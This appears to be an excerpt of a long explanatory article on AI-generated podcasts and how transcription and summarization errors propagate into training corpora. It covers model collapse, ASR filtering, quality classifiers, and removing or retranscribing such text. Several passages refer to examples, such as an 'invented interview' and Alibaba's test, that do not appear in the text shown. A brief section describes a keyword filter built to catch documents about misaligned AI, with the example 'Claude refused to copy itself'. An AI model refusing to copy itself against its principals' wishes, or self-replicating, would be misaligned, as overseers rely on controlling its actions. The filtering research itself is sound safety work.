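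### Once around the loop

Suppose someone gives a new paper about AI to Google's NotebookLM. TechRadar's *'Podslop' is a real and growing problem* explains that the tool can turn a few sources into a show with two AI hosts in a few minutes. A language model writes the script and synthetic voices read it. Speech recognition software then transcribes the episode, another language model summarizes the transcript, and a crawler saves the summary. A later model trains on that summary, and someone asks it to write a new script about the same research.

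Each conversion can damage a claim. As an illustration, say that the script keeps 90% of the claims it covers intact, the transcript 97% and the summary 90%. If the voice makes no mistakes, the share that survives is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

About 79% of claims reach the summary page intact. If the next script is based on that page and the process damages claims at the same rate, 62% are still intact after the second round and 49% after the third. The figure stays at 79% if each script is based on the paper instead, however many episodes people make.

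The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a claim that has survived one step is as likely as any other to survive the next. This is often false. A hedged finding about a method with an odd name is easily damaged at every step, while "the model has 7 billion parameters" is fairly safe throughout. If all the damage fell on the same claims, 90% would survive one round, and if no claim were damaged twice, 77% would. The assumption therefore matters little for one round but a lot for three, because if the same tenth of claims failed every time, 90% would still survive.

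The calculation also leaves out repairs, as when a summarizer turns "softmap" back into "softmax".

Nobody seems to have traced claims through the whole loop, but reporters have documented most of the steps. The news site Indicator found that the AI-hosted show *Durham News Today* released an episode about a student pole vaulter seventeen minutes after Duke University's student newspaper published an article about her. The episode repeated almost all the article's facts, often in the same order. Script-writing can evidently be quite faithful when the source is short and simple.

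The voice step is less reliable than the calculation assumes. A reporter for Indicator heard groans, randomly repeated words and incomprehensible sentences in 202 minutes of shows from Inception Point AI, a company that mass-produces podcasts. One of the company's Spanish-language biographies included an English passage in which an AI tool repeatedly asked for clarification, according to Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*.

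When a name is mispronounced, ASR software can transcribe the sound perfectly and still write the wrong name. Transcribing the episode again with better software can't fix this error, because the error is in the recording.

Machine-written descriptions can also be badly wrong. Podnews reported that the podcast site Goodpods added AI-generated descriptions to some of its show pages, apparently without telling the creators. One description presented a psychedelic horror drama as a show for farmers.

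### How many podcasts are machine-made?

The most widely quoted figure on AI-generated podcasts comes from Podcast Index, an open directory that tracks new podcast feeds, the files that deliver a show's episodes to apps. Citing Bloomberg's coverage, Landymore reports in *Approaching Half of New Podcasts Appear to Be AI Slop* that the directory flagged 4,243 of 10,871 new feeds (39%) as probably AI-generated over nine days in spring 2026.

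The share varies widely from day to day. In mid-April, Podnews found that the directory's 24-hour report classed 45.7% of new shows as possibly AI and 44.6% as likely legitimate. At the end of the month, the trade site radioinfo (2026) and *Podcast Index 2026 Data Analysis* (2026) found a much lower share of possibly AI shows.

| Period in 2026 | New feeds | Flagged as possibly AI |
|---|---|---|
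| 24 hours in mid-April | Not reported | 45.7% |
| Nine days in spring | 10,871 | 39% |
| 24 hours, radioinfo's reading on 30 April | 2,159 | 24.4% |
| 24 hours, 29 to 30 April | 1,387 | 16.7% |

The last two readings cover nearly the same day. The directory's report always shows the latest 24 hours, so the result depends on when someone looks. A single company can also change the result. Inception Point AI released 325 shows on one Tuesday in April, almost a fifth of that day's total.

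Podcast Index uses AI to flag synthetic shows, and none of these reports gives its error rate, so the accuracy of the 39% estimate is unknown. The AI may flag human-made shows that have generic descriptions and miss well-made synthetic ones.

Inception Point AI told Bloomberg in the spring that it had more than 10,000 active shows. By late September its network had 300, and it was no longer trying to make money from them, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). The spring figures therefore partly reflect a company that is now largely inactive. Chief executive Jeanine Wright said in an interview that some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention", but told Podnews that the catalogue itself was never a stunt.

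Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) describes a producer who makes more than 2,000 sports podcasts a day, over a hundred hours of audio, at an apparent cost of five cents. Almost every episode has factual errors, and many names are mispronounced. Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta's Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) reports that Meta's new assistant can research a show, voice it and host it on Meta's servers. By 11 November, Podnews had found more than 20 such shows.

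New feeds are also a poor measure of output. The sports producer's roughly 60,000 podcasts a month would be about 3% of the episode total in PodSubs' *Livewire counts about 2.0 million new podcast episodes in October 2026* (2026), if each podcast is one episode and Livewire counted them all.

Few people seem to listen. The sports network apparently had 158,208 downloads in 30 days, fewer than three per new episode. Most podcast consumers reject AI-generated hosts, according to Sounds Profitable's *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026). TechRadar mentions an exception, an AI-generated show about the Epstein files with more than 2 million downloads.

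Even a show with a small audience can enter a training corpus if its transcript or summary is on a public page, because a crawler saves a page whether or not anyone has read it. The sports producer's hundred hours of audio a day come to about 900,000 words. Nobody has counted how often transcripts or summaries of AI-made shows end up on public pages.

The share of these shows that are about AI is also unknown. The networks in these reports mostly cover sports, local news, wellness and biographies. A show that explains AI papers would be just as easy to make and would have a steady supply of material.

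### Model collapse

Most research on training models on other models' output has not involved audio. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data, until the models misrepresent the original data.

Rare content goes first because every generation trains on a limited sample. If a word makes up a fraction q of a model's output, the chance that it never appears in a sample of M words is

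(1 − q)^M

A method's name that occurs once per million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a million-word sample. For a name ten times as common, the chance is about 0.005%. A model trained only on a sample that lacks the name cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

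Sampling is one cause of this buildup. A model may also be too simple to represent its data, and training is imperfect, so each generation can add errors that weren't in the text it was trained on.

To test this on language models, the researchers fine-tuned successive generations of OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, each on text generated by the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on machine text generated text that mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When they mixed in 10% of the original human text for each generation, performance fell only slightly.

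Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, directly measured the loss of rare words, defined as those outside the 1,000 most common. Le trained very simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each new generation trained on a mixture of the previous model's output and fresh passages from the book.

| Training text for each new generation | Rare words left after 12 generations |
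|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |

A tenth of fresh text contained only 15% of the rare words by itself. The models kept 49% because their own output passed on some of the rare words from earlier fresh text.

A calculation based only on word frequencies predicted these results almost exactly, but it underestimated how many rare words OPT-125m would keep. After ten generations without fresh text, OPT-125m still had 59% of them, compared with the predicted 33%. More words probably survived because each generation started again from Meta's original model, which had learned many rare words from human text. Commercial developers may get similar protection when they reuse older models or data.

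### Adding data or replacing it

The main objection to these experiments is that developers don't discard older internet text every time they train a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. Le's last row shows why this happens. The original book is still in the corpus, so no word can disappear.

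Later work has mostly supported this reply but narrowed it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, although the proof uses artificial examples. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes related work on a more practical case, in which each model trains on only a sample of the accumulated data. The error levelled off in that case.

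Two results that sound contradictory can both be true because they address different questions. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concludes that keeping even 1% real data helps, but its result is about whether quality keeps falling from one generation of models to the next.

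*Position* (2025) argues that much of the dispute comes from conflicting definitions, so researchers can disagree about whether a model has collapsed even when they look at the same results. In Le's experiment, for example, keeping all earlier text preserved every rare word, but the models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on human text still rose by about 30%. That might count as collapse under the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, though it isn't collapse in the everyday sense.

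AI podcasts are therefore unlikely to cause a runaway decline in later models while developers keep their older human text. That text helps least with new research, because a corpus saved in 2024 can't contain a method invented in 2026. If most of the text about that method comes from AI-made shows and summaries, developers will have little human text about it to keep.

Le's formula for the share of facts that a series of models retains in the long run makes this easier to see:

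q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

Here φ is the chance that fresh text supplies a fact in a given generation, σ is the chance that copied text passes it on correctly, and u is the chance that the fact has changed in the meantime. The next table sets σ to 79%, the figure from the invented chain.

| Chance that fresh text supplies the fact (φ) | Chance that the fact changes (u) | Share retained (q) |
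|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 83% |
| 15% | 0% | 46% |
| 15% | 10% | 38% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A result that many people write about is closer to the first row, while a niche one that survives mainly in machine summaries is closer to the others. The formula has the same weakness as the chain because it treats all facts in a row as equally fragile.

Facts about AI change quickly, which makes u important. Le also trained models on 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster the facts changed, the more often the models gave outdated answers. Some models started from the previous generation's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. These models retained more when the facts stayed the same but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. Even an error-free transcript can add to this problem if a guest's remark about "the best model available"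 was true only in the month of the recording.

### Do transcripts fit the theory?

An ordinary machine transcript records a person's words, unlike a sample from a language model. In the invented interview, the software recorded most of the researcher's words correctly. In Le's terms, the transcript is fresh data with noise, so adding it to a corpus should work against collapse.

ASR software resembles a collapsing model in that it tends to replace rare names with more common words. But it does this in a single step, and the loss doesn't grow unless later models train on the transcript.

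Summaries fit the theory of model collapse more closely than transcripts do, because a language model chooses most of the words. But turning transcripts into summaries involves no training, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated rewriting by a fixed model as a separate process from collapse. Such rewriting can even make sentences more varied, though that doesn't help if the claims are wrong. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that language models in collapse experiments can stay fluent while their factual accuracy declines.

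The theory fits best when a language model writes a podcast from memory, because the episode may add mistakes but no information the model didn't already have. An episode based on a new paper brings in outside information, as the one about the pole vaulter did, though less reliably than the paper does.

The collapse experiments also leave out the people who decide which text to publish, share or correct. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts the experiments' closed technical loop with the spread of machine-made language in society, where people or institutions select what lasts. This selection is a safeguard when an editor checks a summary, but it hardly exists at a network that publishes 2,000 podcasts a day.

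Human speech isn't completely free of language models' influence either. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 737,083 hours of podcast conversation for words that ChatGPT favours, after screening out scripted speech. In science and technology shows, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above the expected level in the second year after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to 15% below that level, perhaps because people had learned to associate the word with AI. "Showcase" and "meticulous" stayed more common than before.

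An experiment with 496 people suggests that people pick up words from chatbots. They played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The experiment doesn't show that people also pick up a chatbot's false claims, so a transcript full of words that ChatGPT often uses may still express the speaker's own thinking.

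### Speech recognisers that learn from each other

A smaller version of the loop already exists in speech recognition. Accurate human transcripts are expensive, so developers often train a new recogniser on recordings that an older one has transcribed. OpenAI tried to keep machine transcripts out of Whisper's training data, but other developers now train their systems on Whisper's output.

In *Granary*, Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) describe a large open collection of this kind. They started with about 1.06 million hours of speech in 25 European languages, including part of YouTube-Commons, and used Whisper large-v3 for most of the transcription. Filtering left 643,000 hours and removed more than half of the hours from YouTube-Commons.

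The filters removed recordings whose transcripts had repeated phrases, implausibly long words, or too many or too few characters for the audio's length. They also used lists of phrases that Whisper often hallucinates, such as a French subtitle credit to Radio-Canada. A language model then restored punctuation and capital letters. If the model changed more than 5% of the characters, the researchers kept Whisper's version.

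To see whether the extra care helped, they trained the same small recogniser on two sets of machine transcripts of English speeches from the European Parliament: their own and one from MOSEL, an earlier project that also used Whisper.

| | MOSEL | Granary |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of training speech | 23,500 | 14,000 |
| WER, average of leaderboard tests | 12.68% | 12.57% |
| WER, FLEURS | 15.77% | 13.93% |
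| WER, VoxPopuli | 7.39% | 7.25% |
| WER, Common Voice | 26.16% | 26.40% |

With 40% less speech, the recogniser did slightly better on three of the four measures. Careful filtering can therefore make up for having less data, at least for one generation. The experiment can't show whether errors grow over several rounds, because it had no recogniser trained on human transcripts for comparison and nobody used the new recogniser's transcripts to train another one.

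The filters also target errors that look strange, so they would catch a phrase repeated forty times but miss "didn't" in place of "did". Scattered mistakes like this should do little harm, as with the damaged TED talk transcripts. A recogniser has much less protection if Whisper gets the same AI term wrong in the same way every time, because the sound then always occurs with the wrong spelling.

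## How can such text be recognised in a corpus?

A program can often recognise a rough machine transcript by its layout, punctuation and repetitions. Polished transcripts and machine summaries are much harder to find because they look like ordinary writing. Common quality filters don't solve this because they score only the text of a page and don't compare it with the recording.

### The page and its website

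Some of the best evidence is a page's address, which the crawler stores alongside the text. An address on a podcast site, or one containing the word "transcript", suggests that the page began as speech. A developer could find all of Podsight's machine-written summaries by address alone.

A page's web address also helps a classifier identify its format. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to sort web pages into 24 formats, including "audio transcript", by imitating a much larger model's labels. On pages where the larger model was confident, the small model agreed with it 91.8% of the time when given the text and the address, and 88.9% when given only the text.

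A list of podcast sites will always be incomplete. In the researchers' 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, about 18,500 websites had more than 1,000 pages each, and 14.7 million had fewer. A researcher's personal site with one interview transcript would be among the smaller sites.

A text's date can help show whether a machine produced it. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took its human-written YouTube comments from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before language models were in wide use. The same cut-off would exclude nearly all machine summaries, but not machine transcripts, which already existed by then.

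### Layout and punctuation

A program can easily find time codes and speaker names, but they mainly show that a text began as speech. Human transcribers use them too, and chat logs have a similar layout. Speaker names even suggest an extra processing step after speech recognition. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names because so many of their training transcripts included them, but OpenAI removed this behavior with further training.

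OpenAI also had to separate human transcripts from machine ones. Whisper learned from transcripts on the internet, many of which came from older ASR systems, and its developers didn't want it to copy their style, which they called "transcript-ese". Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe the rules they used:

- A transcript entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case was very unlikely to be human.
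- Older systems often left out paragraph breaks and punctuation that is hard to infer from sound, such as commas and question marks.
- Some systems added basic formatting with simple rules, but a transcript without a single comma could still give them away.

After training a first model, the team ranked its data sources by error rate and size and inspected the worst by hand. They found machine captions that the rules had missed.

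In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) tested similar rules on about 2 million hours of English recordings with transcripts from the internet. They trained the same small speech recogniser on the data each rule kept, then measured its average word error rate on 14 test sets.

| Transcripts removed | Hours removed | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.2% |
| Mostly upper or lower case | 32.0% | 32.4% |
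| Any with a repeated line | 39.9% | 22.7% |
| Repeated line, or mostly upper case | 43.3% | 21.9% |
| Repeated line, or mostly upper or lower case | 53.0% | 22.6% |

Repeated lines were a much better warning sign than missing capitals. Removing lower-case transcripts as well discarded almost 200,000 hours of speech and made the recogniser slightly worse, so the final recipe kept them. The experiment measured which transcripts harm a speech recogniser, but it doesn't show how many of the removed transcripts were machine-written, because nobody had labelled them.

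Rules about punctuation are much less useful today, partly because Whisper itself was trained on transcripts that had passed these rules, so it produces commas, capitals and question marks. Other developers use a language model to add punctuation to transcripts or polish the wording. In the invented interview, the rules would flag "the soft max uh no the temperature we didn't lower that" but not "We didn't lower the temperature."

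Ngo and colleagues also compared each uploaded transcript with a machine transcript of the same recording and removed those that differed too much. This removes captions that belong to another video, but it would usually keep an uploaded machine transcript, which would closely match the one used for comparison. A very close match could be a sign of machine origin, but most text corpora don't include the recording or a second transcript.

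### Loops and stock phrases

Hallucinated text is sometimes easy to find because it repeats itself. The SPoRC podcast corpus, for instance, excludes episodes dominated by a single four-word sequence. A rule like this catches Whisper's loops but also removes the occasional song or chant.

A list of stock phrases needs more care. Barański and colleagues started with everything Whisper had written for audio without speech, then kept only phrases that had appeared more than four times and were unusual in ordinary English. They counted a phrase as unusual if a simple language model gave it a log probability below −10, which excluded "thank you" (−9.22) but kept "thanks for watching" (−13.32).

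Even a complete list of repeated phrases would have missed about a third of the hallucinations in that experiment. Whisper produced 41,231 different texts, and only 1,270 of them appeared more than once.

The list can also raise false alarms, since people who make videos do say "thanks for watching". Barański and colleagues reduced this problem by checking suspicious phrases against the audio. Someone with only the text could at least consider the setting, because the phrase is more suspicious in a news broadcast than at the end of a YouTube tutorial.

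### Words that don't fit

A reader can work out what went wrong in "the well-known to simple data set" by noticing that "to simple" makes no sense there and saying it aloud. A program could do something similar by using a language model to find improbable words, then searching a pronunciation dictionary for words that sound alike and fit better.

This might catch "softmap" in an explanation of softmax. It would miss "didn't" in place of "did", and Candace Wong in place of Candice Wang, because both versions fit. It could also flag correct names that are too new for the language model, such as a real method called SoftMap.

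A cheaper check ignores context and measures how common the words are on average:

score = (1/N) × Σ log P(word)

Here N is the number of words, and P(word) is each word's frequency in a large collection of text. A low score means the text is full of rare or meaningless strings. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes such a filter, used mainly on scanned books to remove pages that the scanning software had garbled.

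The method suits scanning errors, which often produce strings that aren't words. But ASR errors are mostly real words, and they tend to be more common than the ones they replace. When "Gurmukhi" becomes "good monkey", for example, the faulty transcript scores higher than the correct one.

A language model that takes context into account would detect more errors. But conversation is hard to predict even when the transcript is right, as the teaching-video dataset showed, so a strict threshold would remove a lot of accurately transcribed speech.

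The Common Pile removed YouTube transcripts that were probably not in English, too short or too toxic, which left 88% of them. It also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. It didn't apply a likelihood threshold, a quality classifier or the pattern rules it used to remove boilerplate from some other sources. A long loop of "thanks for watching" is in English and not toxic, so it could have passed every filter.

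The team knew that Whisper had produced these transcripts because it had run the software itself, but developers who rely on crawled pages usually have to guess which text is machine-generated.

### Detectors for machine summaries

Time codes and loops are little help in recognising summaries, because language models write them in complete sentences. The obvious tool is a detector of machine-written text, typically a classifier trained on human and model writing. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) mentions a project that used such detectors to resample synthetic training data so that it would be more like human writing.

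A detector estimates whether a person or a model chose the words. It doesn't measure accuracy, so it might flag an accurate machine summary and pass an inaccurate human one. It should usually pass a raw machine transcript, errors included, because a person chose most of the words. A polished transcript is a borderline case because a model has reworded many of the speaker's phrases.

Ordinary corpus filters are poor at detecting machine-written text. Tripto and colleagues had 35 language models write comments on YouTube videos and found that the comments largely passed the kind of filtering that developers apply to pretraining data. Summaries are longer and tidier than comments, so they would probably pass at least as easily.

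### How quality classifiers treat speech

A developer needs examples of good and bad documents to train a quality classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 400,000 documents, half good and half bad. The classifier learns which words and phrases distinguish the two groups.

Two widely used classifiers define "good" text differently, but language models helped define it for both. The developers of FineWeb-Edu had Llama 3 70B grade web pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the good examples for the DCLM classifier included popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and instruction data written by a language model, while the bad examples were ordinary web pages.

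Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to their 200 billion tokens of web text and kept the best-scoring 30 billion each time. The table shows how this changed the share of several formats.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
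| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Each classifier kept 15% of the text overall. For audio transcripts, the rates were

FineWeb-Edu: (30 × 1.7%) / (200 × 2.5%) ≈ 10%

DCLM: (30 × 5.1%) / (200 × 2.5%) ≈ 31%

The two classifiers treat speech in opposite ways. The DCLM classifier may favour it because most of its examples of good text are conversations, which would also explain why it favours comment sections.

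The 2.5% figure is the best available estimate of how much crawled text began as speech, and is higher than the share of YouTube transcripts in open corpora. But the category includes newspaper interviews, court hearings and film transcripts, and doesn't separate human transcripts from machine ones.

A transcript about AI research may score above average, because both classifiers favour science and technology. FineWeb-Edu nearly quadrupled that subject's share and DCLM doubled it. But FineWeb-Edu's classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, less than three minutes of talk. Unless the developer scores a transcript in several pieces, an hour-long interview could pass or fail based only on its greetings and first advert.

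Developers can also choose the mix of formats directly. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix that would most improve a small model's results on two standard tests, and the one they found contained only 0.1% audio transcripts. The tests cover general knowledge and common sense, so learning what researchers say only in interviews would do little to improve a model's results.

### Smooth summaries against faithful transcripts

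These classifiers might remove faithful transcripts and keep smooth but inaccurate summaries. The results for speech support the concern about transcripts for FineWeb-Edu but contradict it for DCLM.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran the closest test of the second half in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions from 0 to 5 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

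| Average score | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Rewritten pages | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |

Style affected the scores, which rose on average after the rewrite in all 26 subject areas tested with FineWeb-Edu. But with a pass mark of 3, only about 5 to 7% of the pages failed in their original form and passed after the rewrite.

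Part of the problem is the grades these classifiers learn from. Three people graded 100 of the pages using the language model's instructions, and their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers picked pages where the rewrite made a big difference, so the gap may be smaller on other pages.

DCLM might also favour machine summaries because many of its examples of good text are machine-written. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar effect in a search model called Contriever. After training on human text, the model strongly preferred human-written passages, scoring +96.4 on a scale where zero means no preference. After training on a machine-written version of the same collection, it scored −49.7, a clear preference for machine text.

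None of this shows that the classifiers score wrong summaries higher than right ones. They score summaries without access to the recording, so two summaries in the same style should get similar scores even if one reverses the finding. Because the classifiers are public, someone could easily test this directly by scoring human transcripts, machine transcripts and machine summaries of the same hundred episodes.

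### Finding the text about AI

A developer who is interested only in talk about AI also needs a topic filter. Tice and colleagues built theirs from lists of words, which worked in two ways:

- **Instant terms.** Any of 221 terms was enough to flag a document. They included names of AI companies, fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "RLHF" and "transformer".
- **Pairs.** A document was also flagged if it contained one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and one of 336 mostly negative words, such as "manipulates" or "dangerous".

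The researchers tuned the lists on 529 documents they had labelled by hand. They wanted to catch all 230 documents that described misaligned AI or similar conflicts while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final lists flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

Those percentages overstate how much of the text was about AI, because the team accepted false alarms to avoid missing relevant text. For example, "transformer" also appears on pages about electricity substations. "Goals" is on the list of negative words, so a page about a school robotics club could be flagged for mentioning the club's goals. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for commercial training runs, although it was good enough for their experiment on how text about AI affects a model's behaviour.

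Long transcripts are especially likely to cause false alarms because the two words in a pair can be anywhere in the document. For example, a transcript will match if a guest mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in the third minute and a dangerous road in the fiftieth.

Word lists also miss garbled names. "Claude refused to copy itself" contains the name of an AI model, but "cloud refused to copy itself" contains nothing that a list would recognise. If a transcript should contain k instant terms, and the software gets each one right with probability r, the chance that it gets all of them wrong is

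(1 − r)^k

At 44%, the worst recall for AI terms in Alibaba's test, the chance that the software gets every term wrong is 18% for three terms and 0.3% for ten. The formula assumes independent errors, so it is too optimistic when the software gets the same name wrong every time. Still, an hour-long interview about AI will nearly always contain some term that the software spelled correctly. The list is more likely to miss short clips, or a talk about one system whose name the software never got right.

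### False alarms at corpus scale

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pages it flags if the text it looks for is rare. Suppose a crawl has 10 billion pages, of which 10 million (0.1%) are machine summaries of recordings. A detector catches 90% of the summaries and wrongly flags 1% of all other pages. These rates are hypothetical.

Correct flags: 10 million × 90% = 9 million

False flags: 9.99 billion × 1% ≈ 100 million

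Share of flags that are correct: 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve flagged pages would not be machine summaries. The next table adds a detector with a tenth as many false alarms, and a search that uses the original detector only on known podcast sites. The last row is based on the assumption that those sites have 10 million pages, 3 million of which are machine summaries.

| Pages checked | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Summaries found |
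|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crawl | 1% | 9 million | 100 million | 8% | 90% |
| Whole crawl | 0.1% | 9 million | 10 million | 47% | 90% |
| Podcast sites only | 1% | 2.7 million | 70,000 | 97% | 27% |

Checking the web address first improves accuracy more than making the detector ten times as selective, but it misses the 7 million summaries on other websites.

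## Should such text be removed, repaired or labelled?

The best-supported way to repair a faulty transcript is to transcribe the recording again using a short list of the names and terms it contains. Machine summaries are harder to repair, so it makes more sense to replace them with the papers or transcripts they summarize. Labels take almost no effort to add, but there is little evidence that they stop a model from learning a plausible error.

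The table applies the recall figures from Alibaba's test to the earlier example of an invented niche term with 20 mentions in clean text and 200 in machine transcripts. Recall was 44% for the worst system, 88% for the best, and 99% for the best with a list of terms.

| Treatment | Correct mentions | Wrong mentions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 112 | 50.9% |
| Remove the transcripts | 20 | 0 | 0% |
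| Add 200 accurate mentions | 308 | 112 | 26.7% |
| Transcribe again with the best system | 196 | 24 | 10.9% |
| Transcribe again with the best system and a list | 218 | 2 | 0.9% |

Removal also takes most of the correct mentions with it. Labelling isn't in the table because it leaves the mentions as they are.

### Removal

Developers can remove a whole topic from the training data without noticeably harming a model's other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter, a keyword list, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. A less strict version used a classifier to check the flagged midtraining documents and removed 4.96% of all midtraining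 documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Removing a topic from training data is more likely to harm a model's knowledge of closely related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how removing medical text affected biology, comparing the removal of whole documents with the removal of only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases did less damage to biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or the humanities.

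A filter for talk about AI would probably pose the same risk to machine learning and programming, though neither experiment tested this. Removing passages would work better for interviews than removing whole documents, because a developer could cut a joke about AI takeover and keep the hour of research around it. The filter would still have to recognise the joke from a transcript that leaves out the laughter.

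*DETER* (2026) points out that filters also make mistakes, leaving some unwanted documents in the training data and removing some useful text. In its largest experiment, a model trained without medical text needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted relearning through 300 million tokens of further training, but that test measured answers to specific questions rather than text prediction. If models can relearn removed material as easily as in the *DETER* experiment, a developer who filters transcripts out of pretraining should also check the midtraining data.

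Removing an interview from the training data doesn't have to make it unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. An assistant with a search tool could therefore read the interview when someone asks about it.

The main argument against removal comes from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each version, often with many passes over the same text. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages with their words in random order.

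This is not yet a reason to stop filtering. The researchers estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ operations, which is 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest training runs.

The result also applies to junk, not falsehoods. False statements can still teach a model errors, as the wrong capitals did in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment. Mohri and colleagues think such statements are rare, because in each of four subjects, pages that supported the right answer to an exam question outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least ten to one. But their collection ends before 2023, and a method that people mostly discuss on podcasts may not have ten correct pages for every wrong one.

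This suggests that fluent mistakes in transcripts are a bigger problem than garbled passages, so filters that remove messy-looking text do little about the errors that matter most.

### Transcribing again

*Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026) describes transcribing a university thermodynamics course with Whisper large-v3. The software consistently wrote "GASB" for "fugacity", a central concept in the course, and "Anaconda equation" for "Antoine equation". When given a short prompt containing the main technical terms, it transcribed "fugacity" correctly throughout but still occasionally got the name "Peng-Robinson" wrong. The paper doesn't report an error rate, so the overall improvement is unknown.

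A repeated error like "GASB" is a particular risk in training data, but one word in the prompt corrected it in every lecture.

The same project nearly eliminated loops. In a first attempt at one lecture, Whisper wrote "Elizabeth" 37 times in a row, and repeated phrases made up 6.4% of the transcript's segments. For the full set of 39 lectures, the researchers penalised repetition and stopped Whisper from using its own earlier output as context. They then had to delete only 4 of 20,361 segments.

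Turning off the earlier context makes some errors more likely, because earlier text helped Alibaba's system write "softmax" instead of "softmap". A list of terms can partly make up for the missing context. Transcribing 35.7 hours of lectures took only 44 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

A developer with thousands of podcasts can't write a list of names and jargon for each episode by hand. Ron, Gilboa and Dubnov (2026) automated this step for basketball commentary in *Enhancing ASR Performance Through LLM-Driven Context Generation*. Whisper made a first transcript, and a language model picked out likely player names and jargon, compared them with official lists, and wrote the best candidates into a short sentence. Whisper then transcribed the audio again with that sentence as a hint. The researchers tested this method and some simpler ones on 421 clips.

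| Method | WER | Clips improved | Clips made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transcript | 21.7% | – | – |
| Second pass with the topic | 23.8% | 20.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o edits the text without the audio | 21.7% | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| Second pass with topic and names | 21.0% | 36.8% | 20.7% |
| Second pass with topic, names, jargon and checks | 18.0% | 40.1% | 7.1% |

Telling Whisper only that the clip was about basketball made the transcripts worse. Giving it names helped, but made the transcripts of a fifth of the clips worse. The last method did much better partly because it discarded doubtful hints before the second pass. It also rejected any new transcript that was less than 80% as long as the first, which happened in almost 10% of clips.

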